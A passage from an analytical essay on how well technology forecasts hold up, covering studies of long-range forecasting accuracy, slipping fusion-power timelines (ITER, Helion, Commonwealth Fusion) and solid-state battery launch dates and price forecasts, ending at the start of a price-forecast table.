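In a smaller exercise in 1981, researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care, nine that they expected to happen within 30 years and nine that they did not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Because the set included both kinds of prediction, this score can be compared with tossing a coin, which would have got nine right on average. The forecasters probably knew something, though 18 predictions are too few to be sure. Most collections contain only predictions that something will happen, so they don't allow this comparison.

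### What the success rates leave out

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviewed several of these studies and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. One was the 2018 study he had commissioned for Open Philanthropy, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

His first objection is that old forecasts are often too vague to score. The RAND study predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and whether that came true depends on how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Mullins recorded how much interpretation each verified forecast needed, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. Dropping the vague forecasts could bias the results, because people may be more precise about the things they understand best.

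A precise forecast can also count as a failure even if it was close. In 1978, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. The study marked the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed window.

Muehlhauser also objects that forecasters seldom say how confident they are. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure, but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their confidence, writing that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of their estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately and called them even bets "give or take a factor of five". That implies a probability of up to 83%, so their confidence in the main list must have been higher. Because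 only about 45% of their forecasts were correct, Muehlhauser judges that they were hugely overconfident. He accepts that this reading is open to dispute, because elsewhere in the book they deny that they are trying to predict anything in particular.

A success rate also needs a baseline for comparison. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 what they thought of Kahn and Wiener's list, so we can't tell how hard it was to get right. Muehlhauser finds the Tauri Group's random guesses unconvincing as a substitute. Some of the scored forecasts were not about timing, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and comparing them with random dates doesn't show how hard they were.

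Mullins also overstates the comparison by concluding that every method was more accurate than an uninformed guess. The expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time and the random guesses 21%. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing unless there was strong evidence that it was worse, and a lack of such evidence does not show that a method was better.

Muehlhauser's objections weaken the overall percentages most. A figure such as "34% at ten years" is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular ten-year claim will come true. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the same people applied the same rules to every forecast, but the forecasts at different horizons were still about different things. A NASA engineer might forecast a satellite for two years ahead and a Moon base for 20, and the Moon base would be harder to predict for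 many reasons besides the date.

### The same question at 5, 10 and 25 years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided many of these problems by asking people for probabilities on questions with clear answers, though the questions were about politics and economics rather than technology. In an often-cited finding, he wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

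The experts' published scores were slightly worse for longer forecasts than for shorter ones. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. They predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes for the shorter forecasts and about 13% for the longer ones. These figures are calculated from scores that Muehlhauser quotes in his notes for Open Philanthropy, where he says he had expected a larger difference.

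Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, dealt mainly with events one to six months away. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at leaning towards the right answer. Superforecasters, the people with the best records, did much better and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

A much longer test became possible in 2022, when 25-year forecasts made in 1997 came due. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups how likely certain countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if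 the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Each person answered the same question for all three periods, so the forecasts differed in horizon but not in subject. Errors grew on both topics the further ahead people forecast, but 2.5 times faster for borders. The average score worsened by about 0.002 per extra year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, or by 0.04 and 0.10 between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts.

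Part of that increase occurs because more of these changes happen over longer periods. Few happen within five years, so anyone who always says "no" gets a good score. After 25 years, 12% of the possible nuclear changes and 23% of the possible border changes had happened, so always saying "no" would have scored 0.12 and 0.23. Comparing forecasters with simple rules like this is a fairer test. At 10 and 25 years, the nuclear experts easily beat both a forecast of no change and a forecast that gave every country the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. They also did better than participants from other fields, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057. The border experts did not do better than participants from other fields, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

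Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and rushed. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most of them answered the nuclear questions, which covered 20 countries, in about an hour. They could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear result depends on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a "sporting chance".

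## Fusion: published statements, programme plans and company dates

A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei at temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. To be useful as a power source, it must release more energy than it takes in, and its operators must turn the surplus into electricity cheap enough to sell.

"Net energy" from fusion can mean that the fuel released more energy than was delivered to it, or that the machine produced more electricity than it used. Only one machine has reached the first milestone, and none has reached the second. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US laboratory that fires lasers at fuel pellets, got more energy out of a pellet than the lasers had put into it. But the lasers use far more electricity than the energy they deliver. The physicist John Holdren calculates, in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence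 of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), that NIF's best shot would have yielded about an eightieth of the electricity it consumed. Most other leading machines are tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. For the best tokamak run, at the Joint European Torus in England in 2023, Holdren puts the shortfall at a factor of about 70.

### What early researchers expected

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control. Tokamaks in the US and Britain released several megawatts of fusion power for about a second in the 1990s, and if that counts as success, the slip ratio is about 2. If Bhabha meant a practical source of electricity, the ratio is at least 3.6 and still rising.

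In February 1968, David Rose told Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later (Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*). That put fusion power on the grid 25 to 35 years away, though the magazine's heading was "Power within 30 years". Even against Rose's latest date, 2003, the slip ratio is at least 1.7.

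The physicist Richard Post was more optimistic. In *Fusion*, Post (1971) expected the first applications in the 1980s and the technology to be "in full swing by 1990", which gives a ratio of at least 3. His reasons were that researchers had learned to suppress the worst instabilities in the hot fuel and that a Soviet tokamak had just set a record for holding it. He also admitted that nobody had done a decisive experiment and that his colleagues had a history of "premature rejoicing".

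In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) recalls an even worse pattern, in which the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. That would be a drift rate of +1. The dated statements are less regular. Research began in about 1951. Bhabha gave a horizon of 20 years when the field was about four years old, Rose gave 25 to 35 when it was 17, and Post gave 9 to 18 when it was 20.

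### Is fusion always 30 years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke on 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They took each publication's figure for how many years away fusion was and assigned it to one of two milestones: a demonstration plant that sends power to the grid, or a commercial plant. Then they fitted straight lines and curves to the figures.

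They concluded that the joke is wrong. In their summary, the horizon was 19.3 years three decades ago, rose to 28.3 a decade later, then eased to 27.8 and has now fallen to 17.8, so progress is "accelerating". These four figures match their curve for demonstration plants at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. Adding each horizon to its year gives a less cheerful picture:

| Year | Stated horizon (years) | Target date | Drift rate since the previous row |
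|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | +0.90 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | −0.05 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | −1.00 |

The target date moved 19 years later in the first decade and nearly 10 years later in the second, when fusion stayed almost the same number of years away, as the joke says. After 2012 the date did not change. This was an improvement on the previous 20 years, but the time remaining fell only because years passed.

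The 1992 figure is also shaky. Only one of the 23 figures for demonstration plants dates from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 report with the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", and the past tense suggests the writer may have been describing an earlier hope.

The straight lines have slopes of −0.25 for demonstration plants and −0.43 for commercial ones, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two. At these slopes, the target dates receded by about nine months a year for demonstration plants and seven months a year for commercial ones. Neither slope is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17). If the horizon had no trend, slopes at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about one time in five or six, so the straight lines can't rule out the constant horizon described in the joke.

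The curves fit better than the straight lines and are statistically significant, but they can't be used to predict the future. If we extend the curve for demonstration plants, the horizon reaches zero in about 2031. If we extend the straight line through the same figures, it reaches zero in about 2105. The straight line for commercial plants reaches zero in about 2100, five years before the one for demonstration plants. Takeda and colleagues did not extrapolate any of them.

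A bigger problem is that 11 of the 26 figures for commercial plants come from people repeating some version of the joke, or arguing with it. The physicist Francis Chen wrote a book partly "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", and Takeda and colleagues counted this as a forecast of 50 years. They argue that people who quote a number probably share the sentiment behind it. But in their table, the number in the joke is 50 years in every version from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 onwards. Some of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion may therefore reflect a change in how people tell the joke.

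Some entries have smaller faults. One from 2020, scored as a demonstration plant 15 years away, is about the first sustained fusion reaction, not electricity. Another, from 2021, mentions a machine due to start in 2025 and commercial reactors in the 2030s, but its score is 19 years, which would mean 2040.

Garry McCracken and Peter Stott wrote in the 2005 edition of their book on fusion that a power plant could be feeding the grid "within 30 years", and repeated the phrase in the 2012 edition. Their estimate of the time remaining did not change between editions (a drift rate of 0), which fits the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. A 2005 history of the US programme gave 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant, which nobody has built.

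The cautious forecasts have done better. In 1989 a committee chaired by Holdren put large-scale commercial use at 2015 at the earliest and "probably 2030 and beyond". Holdren now says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. A "no earlier than" claim is easy to get right when everything runs late, as with Brooks's predictions about electric cars. Even so, Holdren's probable earliest date has slipped by 20 years over the past 37.

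Shutaro Takeda, the paper's lead author, is a co-founder and chief strategist of Kyoto Fusioneering, a company that develops equipment for fusion plants. This role doesn't make the paper wrong, and all 45 quotations were published, so anyone can check it. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (May 2026), Takeda cited the fall from 28.3 to 17.8 years as evidence of progress but left out the earlier figure of 19.3. Takeda also warned that the public may now expect too much. When a poll asked 4,000 people in Japan when fusion would first generate electricity, the most common answer was "within 10 years" (27%).

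### Dates that depended on money

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on a lack of funding. *Your Book Review* (2022), an essay by an anonymous plasma physicist on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 1976 plan in which US energy officials set out several possible budgets and when each would deliver fusion. Depending on the budget, the country could have had fusion in 15 to 30 years, or roughly between 1990 and 2005. The plan also included a budget that would maintain existing laboratories but build nothing new, which the officials labelled "fusion never". According to the reviewer, actual funding has been lower than that. In 2016 the US government spent twice as much on peanut subsidies as on fusion research.

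This excuse is better than most because the planners named their condition in advance and it was not met, so it is fairer to void the 1976 dates than to count them as misses. The pattern of technical progress also gives the excuse some support. Physicists measure how close a fuel is to useful fusion by multiplying its density, its temperature and the time for which the machine holds its heat. This "triple product" doubled every 1.8 years from 1970 until about 2000, then almost stopped rising. According to the reviewer, it stalled because medium-sized machines had done all they could and no single country would pay for a large one. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected a commercial reactor in 2005. Extending a measured trend was among the more accurate methods in the Tauri Group's studies, but it fails when the next step costs ten times as much as the last.

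The funding excuse applies only to people who said their predictions depended on funding. As reported, neither Bhabha's prediction nor Rose's mentioned money. Post did say that budgets would have to grow. US spending on fusion then rose steeply during the 1970s, but the 1980s brought no applications, perhaps because spending needed to keep rising.

Nobody knows whether the full budget would have produced a reactor by 1990. The planners were estimating the cost of solving problems they had not yet met. When Gizmodo asked researchers in 2026 what was holding fusion back, Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, blamed a lack of funding. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California blamed materials that can't survive inside a reactor, and Takeda thought the hardest part was making all the systems work together. More money would have helped with those problems, but it might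 not have solved them within 15 years.

In 1976, predicting when fusion would arrive also required predicting how much funding Congress would provide, and the plan could not help with that. The plan was also a request for money, which was a strong reason to make the well-funded versions look attractive.

### ITER's successive schedules

Europe, the US, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and India eventually agreed to fund a large machine, ITER, a tokamak now under construction in southern France. Its designers want ten times as much energy from fusion as they put into heating the fuel. ITER will not generate electricity, which they leave to a later demonstration plant.

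The partners have set four main schedules since signing their agreement. Below, "first operation" means the first hot gas in the machine, and "full fuel" means deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily.

| Schedule | First operation | Horizon | Full fuel | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | | |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years | 2027 | 17 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | 2035 | 19 years |
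| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years | 2039 | 15 years |

In 2006, ITER was scheduled to begin operating in ten years, in 2016. In 2024, its scheduled start was again ten years away, in 2034, so the drift rate over those 18 years was 0. If the 2034 date holds, ITER will have taken 28 years from the 2006 schedule to begin operating instead of ten, a slip ratio of 2.8.

The 2024 delay was smaller than it looks because the first milestone changed. Under the 2016 schedule, the operators would have run a brief test in 2025, then spent years installing the rest of the equipment. They now plan to start later with a more complete machine, so the first operation slipped by nine years but the full-fuel date slipped by only four. Between 2010 and 2024, the full-fuel horizon shrank from 17 years to 15, a drift rate of about −0.14. This is still poor progress for a project with a building site and a signed agreement.

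A few years without a new delay are weak evidence that a large project's schedule is right, because managers tend to announce delays in jumps, as the Webb telescope's did. ITER's 2016 schedule still looked sound in 2022, when the anonymous reviewer wrote that the project had largely kept to its plan since a change of leadership in 2014, with no delay longer than six months. The reviewer gave ITER a 50% chance of producing at least five times its heating energy by 2035. In 2024 the partners postponed using the fuel it needs for that until 2039.

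In late November 2026, engineers lowered into place the seventh of nine segments of ITER's doughnut-shaped chamber, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by the middle of 2027.

### Company dates

Private companies have generally given earlier dates than governments. By late 2026 none of them had sold any electricity from fusion.

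The aerospace company Lockheed Martin said in 2014 that within five years it would have a prototype of a power plant small enough to fit on a truck. Eight years later, the anonymous reviewer noted that the company had not yet published evidence of a fully ionised gas, a basic requirement for fusion. Michl Binderbauer, chief executive of the Californian company TAE Technologies, said in January 2019 that commercialisation would come within five years. The Canadian company General Fusion said in 2021 that it would be running a demonstration plant at Culham in England in 2025, but it later turned to a smaller test machine in Canada.

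The table adds two other companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion Energy. None of the milestones has happened yet, so every ratio is a minimum.

| Company and date of claim | Milestone | Target date | Slip ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, 2014 | A working fusion reactor | 2017 | at least 4 |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | Prototype of a truck-sized plant | 2019 | at least 2.4 |
| TAE, 2019 | Commercialisation | 2024 | at least 1.6 |
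| General Fusion, 2021 | Demonstration plant at Culham | 2025 | at least 1.2 |
| Helion, 2021 | More electricity out than in | 2024 | at least 1.6 |
| Commonwealth, 2021 | SPARC test machine finished | 2025 | at least 1.1 |
| Helion, 2023 | Power plant online | 2028 | not yet due |

The newer claims have lower ratios partly because less time has passed since they were made. The 2014 Helion entry is also debatable, because the company has built several machines that produce fusion reactions. None has been shown to produce net power, which is presumably what investors took "reactor" to mean.

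Commonwealth, which was spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has the least bad record. Its SPARC machine is a tokamak like ITER, but stronger magnets allow it to be much smaller. The company began construction in 2021 and planned to finish in 2025, but was still completing assembly in August 2026. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) said that operation would start "in coming months". He gave no date for the more important milestone of getting more energy out of the fuel than goes into heating it.

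Commonwealth's delay was probably smaller partly because it needed fewer things to go right. Researchers have decades of measurements from tokamaks, and the main novelty was the magnets, which the company tested in 2021 and 2024 before relying on them. SPARC's designers also aim to produce more than ten times the energy used to heat the plasma, so they could fall well short and still break even. These advantages make the physics milestone more believable than the commercial one. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company's first power plant, a 400-megawatt station in Virginia, is due to supply the grid in the early 2030s. A power plant must also make its own tritium and survive years of radiation damage, and SPARC will leave much of that untested.

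### Helion's 2028 contract

Helion's machines fire two rings of hot gas into each other, squeeze them with magnets and collect electricity directly as the gas expands, without boiling water to turn a turbine. In May 2023 the company agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant in Washington state. The plant would go online in 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts within a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup says its first fusion plant is five years away* (2023). In testimony to Congress a month later, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, set a goal of deploying hundreds of fusion plants a year by the 2030s (*Written Testimony of David Kirtley*, 2023).

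Kirtley had given early dates before. According to the nuclear trade publication NEI Magazine, he said in 2014 that Helion could have a reactor running in three years. When Helion raised $500 million in 2021, it expected its seventh prototype, Polaris, to produce more electricity than it used as soon as 2024.

Since then, Helion has kept its 2028 date but changed what it promises for that year. In February 2026 Kirtley told Fortune (2026) that the company was still on schedule for "first electrons to the grid in 2028", though it had not begun assembling the plant's reactor. By September Helion promised only "initial operations" in 2028 on its website, without defining them (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). A Helion director had said at a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power would not come before 2029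 or 2030. The company had also dropped net electricity as its goal for Polaris, and now aims to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it made.

Measured by the year alone, the drift rate is exactly −1, which makes the project look on time. Part of the change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 announcement already allowed up to a year after 2028 for reaching full power. The Polaris change is harder to excuse. Helion said that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, but every fusion developer is trying to reach that milestone.

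The timing also looks suspicious. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and NEI Magazine's report on the deal listed delivering at least 50 megawatts by 2028 among the uses of the money. The director's admission came that summer. We would expect this order of events if a company chose its dates strategically. But one case can't establish a motive, and the report may have merged the start date with the full-power date.

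Helion faces financial penalties if it misses the contract's deadline, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. How much it stands to lose depends on the size of the penalties and what triggers them. The director said that the contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity. A modest penalty would also be small compared with the $1.5 billion that the date helped to raise.

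Physicists object to Helion's approach as well as its schedule. John Slough, whose research led to Helion and who has since left the company, argues that the collisions make the gas too unstable to hold its energy. A group led by the German plasma physicist Karl Lackner disputes Helion's assumption that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons. Helion answers that each pulse ends before these problems can develop. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument because the company publishes very little data on how its machines perform, as Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* points out.

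In 2026 Helion was building a test machine less than an eighth the size of Polaris to study how the plasma rings form and merge. It needed the results before it could settle the power plant's design, which left about two years to finish the design, build the reactor and make it work. Helion could connect something to the grid by the end of 2028, but it looks very unlikely to be selling 50 megawatts of fusion power by the end of 2029.

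### The industry's answer: the 2030s

Most other companies have set later dates. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, in which three in four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Four years later, according to Neuhauser, almost every developer except Helion was still aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. The industry's target has therefore stayed the same for four years, as the target in Takeda's fitted curve did in the decade before.

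Some experts now give earlier dates than they used to. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worked on a US government report that set a target of 2040 for the first pilot plant. He told Scientific American that the 2030s now look feasible, though not for any one company working alone.

The survey is weak evidence that the schedules are sound. Its respondents change from year to year as failed companies drop out and new ones join. "The 2030s" also covers ten years, so a company that meant 2031 when it answered in 2022 could slip by eight years and still give the same answer.

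## Batteries: announced launch dates and cost forecasts

No fusion company has sold any power yet, but manufacturers have sold lithium-ion batteries since 1991, so price forecasts for batteries can be checked as well as launch dates. Developers of new designs mostly announced launch dates that were too early, and most of the prices that analysts forecast for lithium-ion batteries were too high.

### From a laboratory cell to a factory

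A lithium-ion cell charges and discharges by moving lithium ions through a liquid between two electrodes. In most electric cars, the ions settle in a graphite electrode (the anode) while the battery charges. A solid-state cell replaces the liquid with a solid, such as a ceramic or a sulfide compound.

The main attraction is that a solid might let manufacturers replace the graphite with lithium metal, which holds more energy for its weight. Researchers have tried to use lithium metal safely since the early 1990s, but it can catch fire on contact with the liquid, as Axios' *Toyota claims a leap that would vastly increase electric-car range* explains. It also grows needles that can pierce the layer between the electrodes and short-circuit the cell. The Californian company QuantumScape estimated in its *Investor Presentation* (2020) that its cells would raise a luxury car's range from 400 to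 730 kilometres with a pack of the same size.

After a cell works well in the laboratory, several problems remain, including yield, the share of cells that come off the line without a fault. If a cell contains 24 ceramic layers and one flawed layer ruins it, 79% of cells will work when 99% of layers are sound, but only 29% will work when 95% are sound. A large car pack would need nearly 5,000 cells of the size QuantumScape makes, or more than 100,000 layers.

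Pressure is another problem, because the layers can lose contact as the cell swells and shrinks. QuantumScape, a competitor that uses a different material, argues that the sulfide-electrolyte cells of Toyota, Samsung SDI and Solid Power need high pressure and wear out too quickly. In 2023, Toyota's own president, Koji Sato, also called durability a long-standing issue, according to DIGITIMES. In QuantumScape's best-known durability result, the top-performing cell in a Volkswagen test still held more than 95% of its original energy after 1,000 full cycles.

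The last problem is cost. Sato said Toyota must reach a certain volume before it can start cutting costs, but few people will buy an expensive battery. This may be why developers tend to start with sports cars.

### Announced dates and what happened

The table gives each company's position in December 2026. If a company gave a range or a vague date, the slip ratio uses the latest date that fits its wording.

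| Company and date of claim | Milestone | Target date | Position in December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson, September 2017 | Electric car on sale | 2020 | Cancelled in 2019 | none |
| Fisker, November 2017 | Solid-state cells ready for car production | about 2023 | Dropped by 2021 | none |
| Toyota, December 2017 | Solid-state batteries commercialised | early 2020s | Not on sale | at least 1.5 |
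| QuantumScape, November 2020 | Start of production | second half of 2024 | Sample cells from a pilot line | at least 1.5 |
| NIO, January 2021 | Car pack with "solid-state" cells | end of 2022 | Semi-solid pack for rent since June 2024 | 1.7 |
| BMW, May 2021 | Demonstrator car | "well before 2025" | Test car on the road since May 2025 | at least 1.1 |
| Solid Power, May 2021 | First cell design commercialised | 2026 | Cells in test vehicles | due this month |
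| Toyota, October 2023 | Production for electric cars begins | 2027–28 | Preparing a supply chain | not yet due |
| Samsung SDI, July 2026 | Mass production | second half of 2027 | Preparing its Ulsan plant | not yet due |
| BYD, September 2026 | First solid-state car | 2027 | Not on sale | not yet due |

The deadlines for six of these claims have clearly passed, and none was met. The table lists only well-known announcements, so this result can't be used as a failure rate.

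NIO, a Chinese carmaker, has delivered cells to customers, which makes it look like an exception, but those cells are semi-solid, meaning they still contain some liquid. They are easier to make than fully solid cells, so they don't show that a factory can produce the fully solid kind. The distinction isn't sharp, since QuantumScape also puts a gel containing liquid in its positive electrode.

A test car is an even weaker milestone than a rented pack. In a joint press release issued by BMW's DiIanni, the partners promised the demonstrator separately from an "automotive-compatible" battery, which they expected only by the end of the decade. BMW was slightly late with the demonstrator, and its date for the battery has not arrived. According to electrive's *Solid Power fuses with holding company for IPO* (2021), Solid Power, the American company that supplied the cells, said its first design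 would be on the market by 2026. If "by 2026" meant before the year began, Solid Power has already missed that date.

The two abandoned projects failed for different reasons. The British appliance maker Dyson had bought a solid-state battery company, but it cancelled its car because it could not make it profitable, so its launch date is weak evidence about batteries. Henrik Fisker, whose American start-up had advertised a 500-mile range and one-minute charging, told The Verge in 2021 that the last 10% of the work had turned out to be much harder than the first 90%.

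*Solid-State Production Timelines* (Hawkins, 2026) compares five leading programmes, including those of Toyota, QuantumScape, Samsung SDI and Solid Power. All five had working cells in a laboratory or test vehicle, but none had run a very large production line making cells for sale. Hawkins concludes that the delays come from scaling up manufacturing, not from cell chemistry. That fits QuantumScape better than Toyota, whose president still described durability as a problem six years after the company gave its first launch date.

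Samsung SDI's target has been steadier. In 2024 the South Korean company was aiming for mass production in 2027, and Gasgoo's *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (2026) reports the same year, so the drift rate is −1. Johnson's *BYD is 'leading' the solid-state battery race* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker BYD is also aiming for 2027. Both dates could still slip, since companies often announce delays shortly before a product is due.

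### Toyota's successive dates

In July 2017 a Japanese newspaper reported that Toyota would start selling a car with a solid-state battery in 2022. According to Autovista24's *Toyota plans mass EV production in China from 2019*, a spokeswoman confirmed only that the company aimed to make the batteries commercially available by the early 2020s. In a speech that October, Toyota (2017) gave the same date and said that more than 200 engineers were working on the technology. The company repeated the date in December.

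In June 2019 Toyota's research chief, Shigeki Terashi, said he would like the company to unveil a solid-state battery in time for the 2020 Olympics, "if possible". Motor Authority's headline, *Toyota accelerates target for EV with solid state battery to 2020*, presented this as a target for a car, although Terashi had spoken only of showing the battery to the public. Anyone judging Toyota's forecasts by the headline would wrongly count this as a missed target.

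In October 2023, Toyota (2023) and the oil company Idemitsu, which makes the solid electrolyte, announced that they would commercialise the batteries in 2027–28. Full-scale mass production would follow after 2030, according to DIGITIMES. If "early 2020s" meant the end of 2023 at the latest, the target date had moved back five years in just under six years. The stated horizon therefore shrank only from 6.0 years to 5.2, a drift rate of −0.14.

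Toyota has kept to a launch date of 2027–28 since then. By late 2025 it was promising a production car by 2028, starting with a performance model (Autocar's *Toyota to use solid-state battery in "high-power" EV in 2027* (2025)). Carscoops' *New Lexus Supercar To Debut Toyota's Solid-State Batteries* (2026) identifies that model as a Lexus. Electrek reports that Idemitsu's electrolyte plant should be complete by the end of 2027 and will make several hundred tons a year, and it expects limited batches at first. A small number of expensive cars in 2028 therefore looks plausible. The 2017 claim would then have a slip ratio of about 1.7 or 1.8, and the launch would be much smaller than most people probably imagined in 2017.

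### QuantumScape's 2020 schedule

QuantumScape's early plans are unusually easy to check because the company gave investors yearly figures. In September 2020 it was preparing to join the stock market by merging with a listed shell company. It forecast the following:

| Year | Production capacity (gigawatt-hours a year) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.25 | $14 million |
| 2025 | 0.75 | $39 million |
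| 2026 | 6 | $275 million |
| 2027 | 46 | $3.2 billion |
| 2028 | 91 | $6.4 billion |

QuantumScape's planned 2028 capacity would have supplied about 910,000 cars. When its merger closed in November 2020, the company said the deal had raised about $680 million, and it expected the money to last until production began in the second half of 2024. Fortune (2020) reported that Volkswagen, QuantumScape's largest shareholder, hoped to produce car batteries with the technology in 2025.

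QuantumScape had not yet shown a complete multi-layer cell when it published results in December 2020. lacey.se's *Live-tweeting the QuantumScape reveal* (2020), a battery specialist's commentary, pointed out that the results seemed to come only from single-layer cells. QuantumScape's slides listed the remaining steps as better yield of the separator (the ceramic sheet between the electrodes), a multi-layer cell and high-volume manufacturing. The schedule allowed four years for all of this, which left little room for delays.

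QuantumScape has made progress since then, but much more slowly. According to its *Investor Presentation* (2026), the company sent its first prototypes to carmakers in 2022, shipped small numbers of a more advanced version in 2024, and showed a racing motorcycle running on its cells in September 2025. Its latest process heat-treats separators about 25 times faster than the one it used in 2023, which suggests the earlier process was far from ready for mass production.

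According to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal, QuantumScape's pilot line in San Jose was making sample cells by October 2026, and the company expected to begin commercial production on a new line in 2028. The new line would make 0.1 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, less than half the capacity planned for 2024 and about a nine-hundredth of that planned for 2028. That is enough for 1,000 cars with large packs, although QuantumScape is also aiming at data centres, aircraft and defence. If production starts in 2028, the slip ratio will be between 1.7 and 2.0. This ratio leaves out most of the shortfall because it doesn't account for how much smaller the new line is than the factory originally planned.

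The company's income could similarly mislead someone scoring its forecasts. QuantumScape invoiced customers for $19.5 million in 2025, about half the 2025 revenue it had forecast in 2020. But the forecast was for revenue from making batteries, and much of the invoiced money was Volkswagen's contribution to development costs. The company warns that these invoices are not a substitute for revenue.

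QuantumScape has also changed its business plan. In 2020 it planned to own a share of huge factories, but it now intends to license its technology to manufacturers that build their own. In 2026 it revised its agreement with PowerCo, Volkswagen's battery company, and cut the possible payments from about $131 million to $75 million. On an investor call in July, a UBS analyst noted that the new milestones had shifted from delivering and validating cells towards developing technology. QuantumScape (2026) replied that the aims were unchanged, that the two companies revise the agreement every year, and that lower costs would offset the smaller payments. Even if all of that is true, outsiders now have fewer delivery dates to check.

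### Lithium-air: a date with nothing left behind it

Some target dates lapse because researchers stop working on the idea. In 2009 IBM started the Battery 500 project to build a battery that could take a car 500 miles on one charge. It chose lithium-air, in which lithium reacts with oxygen from the air. Because the car does not have to carry the oxygen, a lithium-air battery could in theory store far more energy for its weight than a lithium-ion one. In early 2012 IBM's researchers expected a full-scale prototype in 2013 and commercial batteries around 2020, *New Scientist* reported.

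By then they had already measured the gases that their cells released while charging, and found that cells with a common type of solvent gave off mostly carbon dioxide instead of oxygen. This was a serious problem because the cells, which had seemed to recharge, were consuming their own solvent. Other solvents worked better but didn't solve the problem. IBM's researchers later turned to other chemistries, and in December 2019, just before the 2020 date, the company announced a different battery, with materials that could come from seawater.

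Lithium-air therefore has no slip ratio and belongs in a count of abandoned projects. In 2012 an investor could not have known which new chemistries would be delayed and which would be abandoned. Two of the ten claims in the table of launch dates were also abandoned, and including them matters more to an investor than whether the slip ratio is 1.5 or 1.7.

### Price forecasts that were too high

Forecasts of lithium-ion prices were mostly too pessimistic. The research firm BloombergNEF, which surveys the industry every year, put the average price of a battery pack at about $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, $137 in 2020 and $108 in 2025. At those prices, the pack for a mid-sized electric car would have cost about $75,000 in 2010 and $8,000 in 2025.

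Two consultancies published forecasts early enough to compare with these figures. In *Batteries for Electric Cars* (2010), the Boston Consulting Group expected carmakers to pay $360 to $440 per kilowatt-hour in 2020. In *Battery technology charges ahead* (2012), McKinsey came closer, forecasting $200 in 2020 and $160 in 2025.

| Forecast | Price per kilowatt-hour | Expected by | Reached by | Slip ratio |
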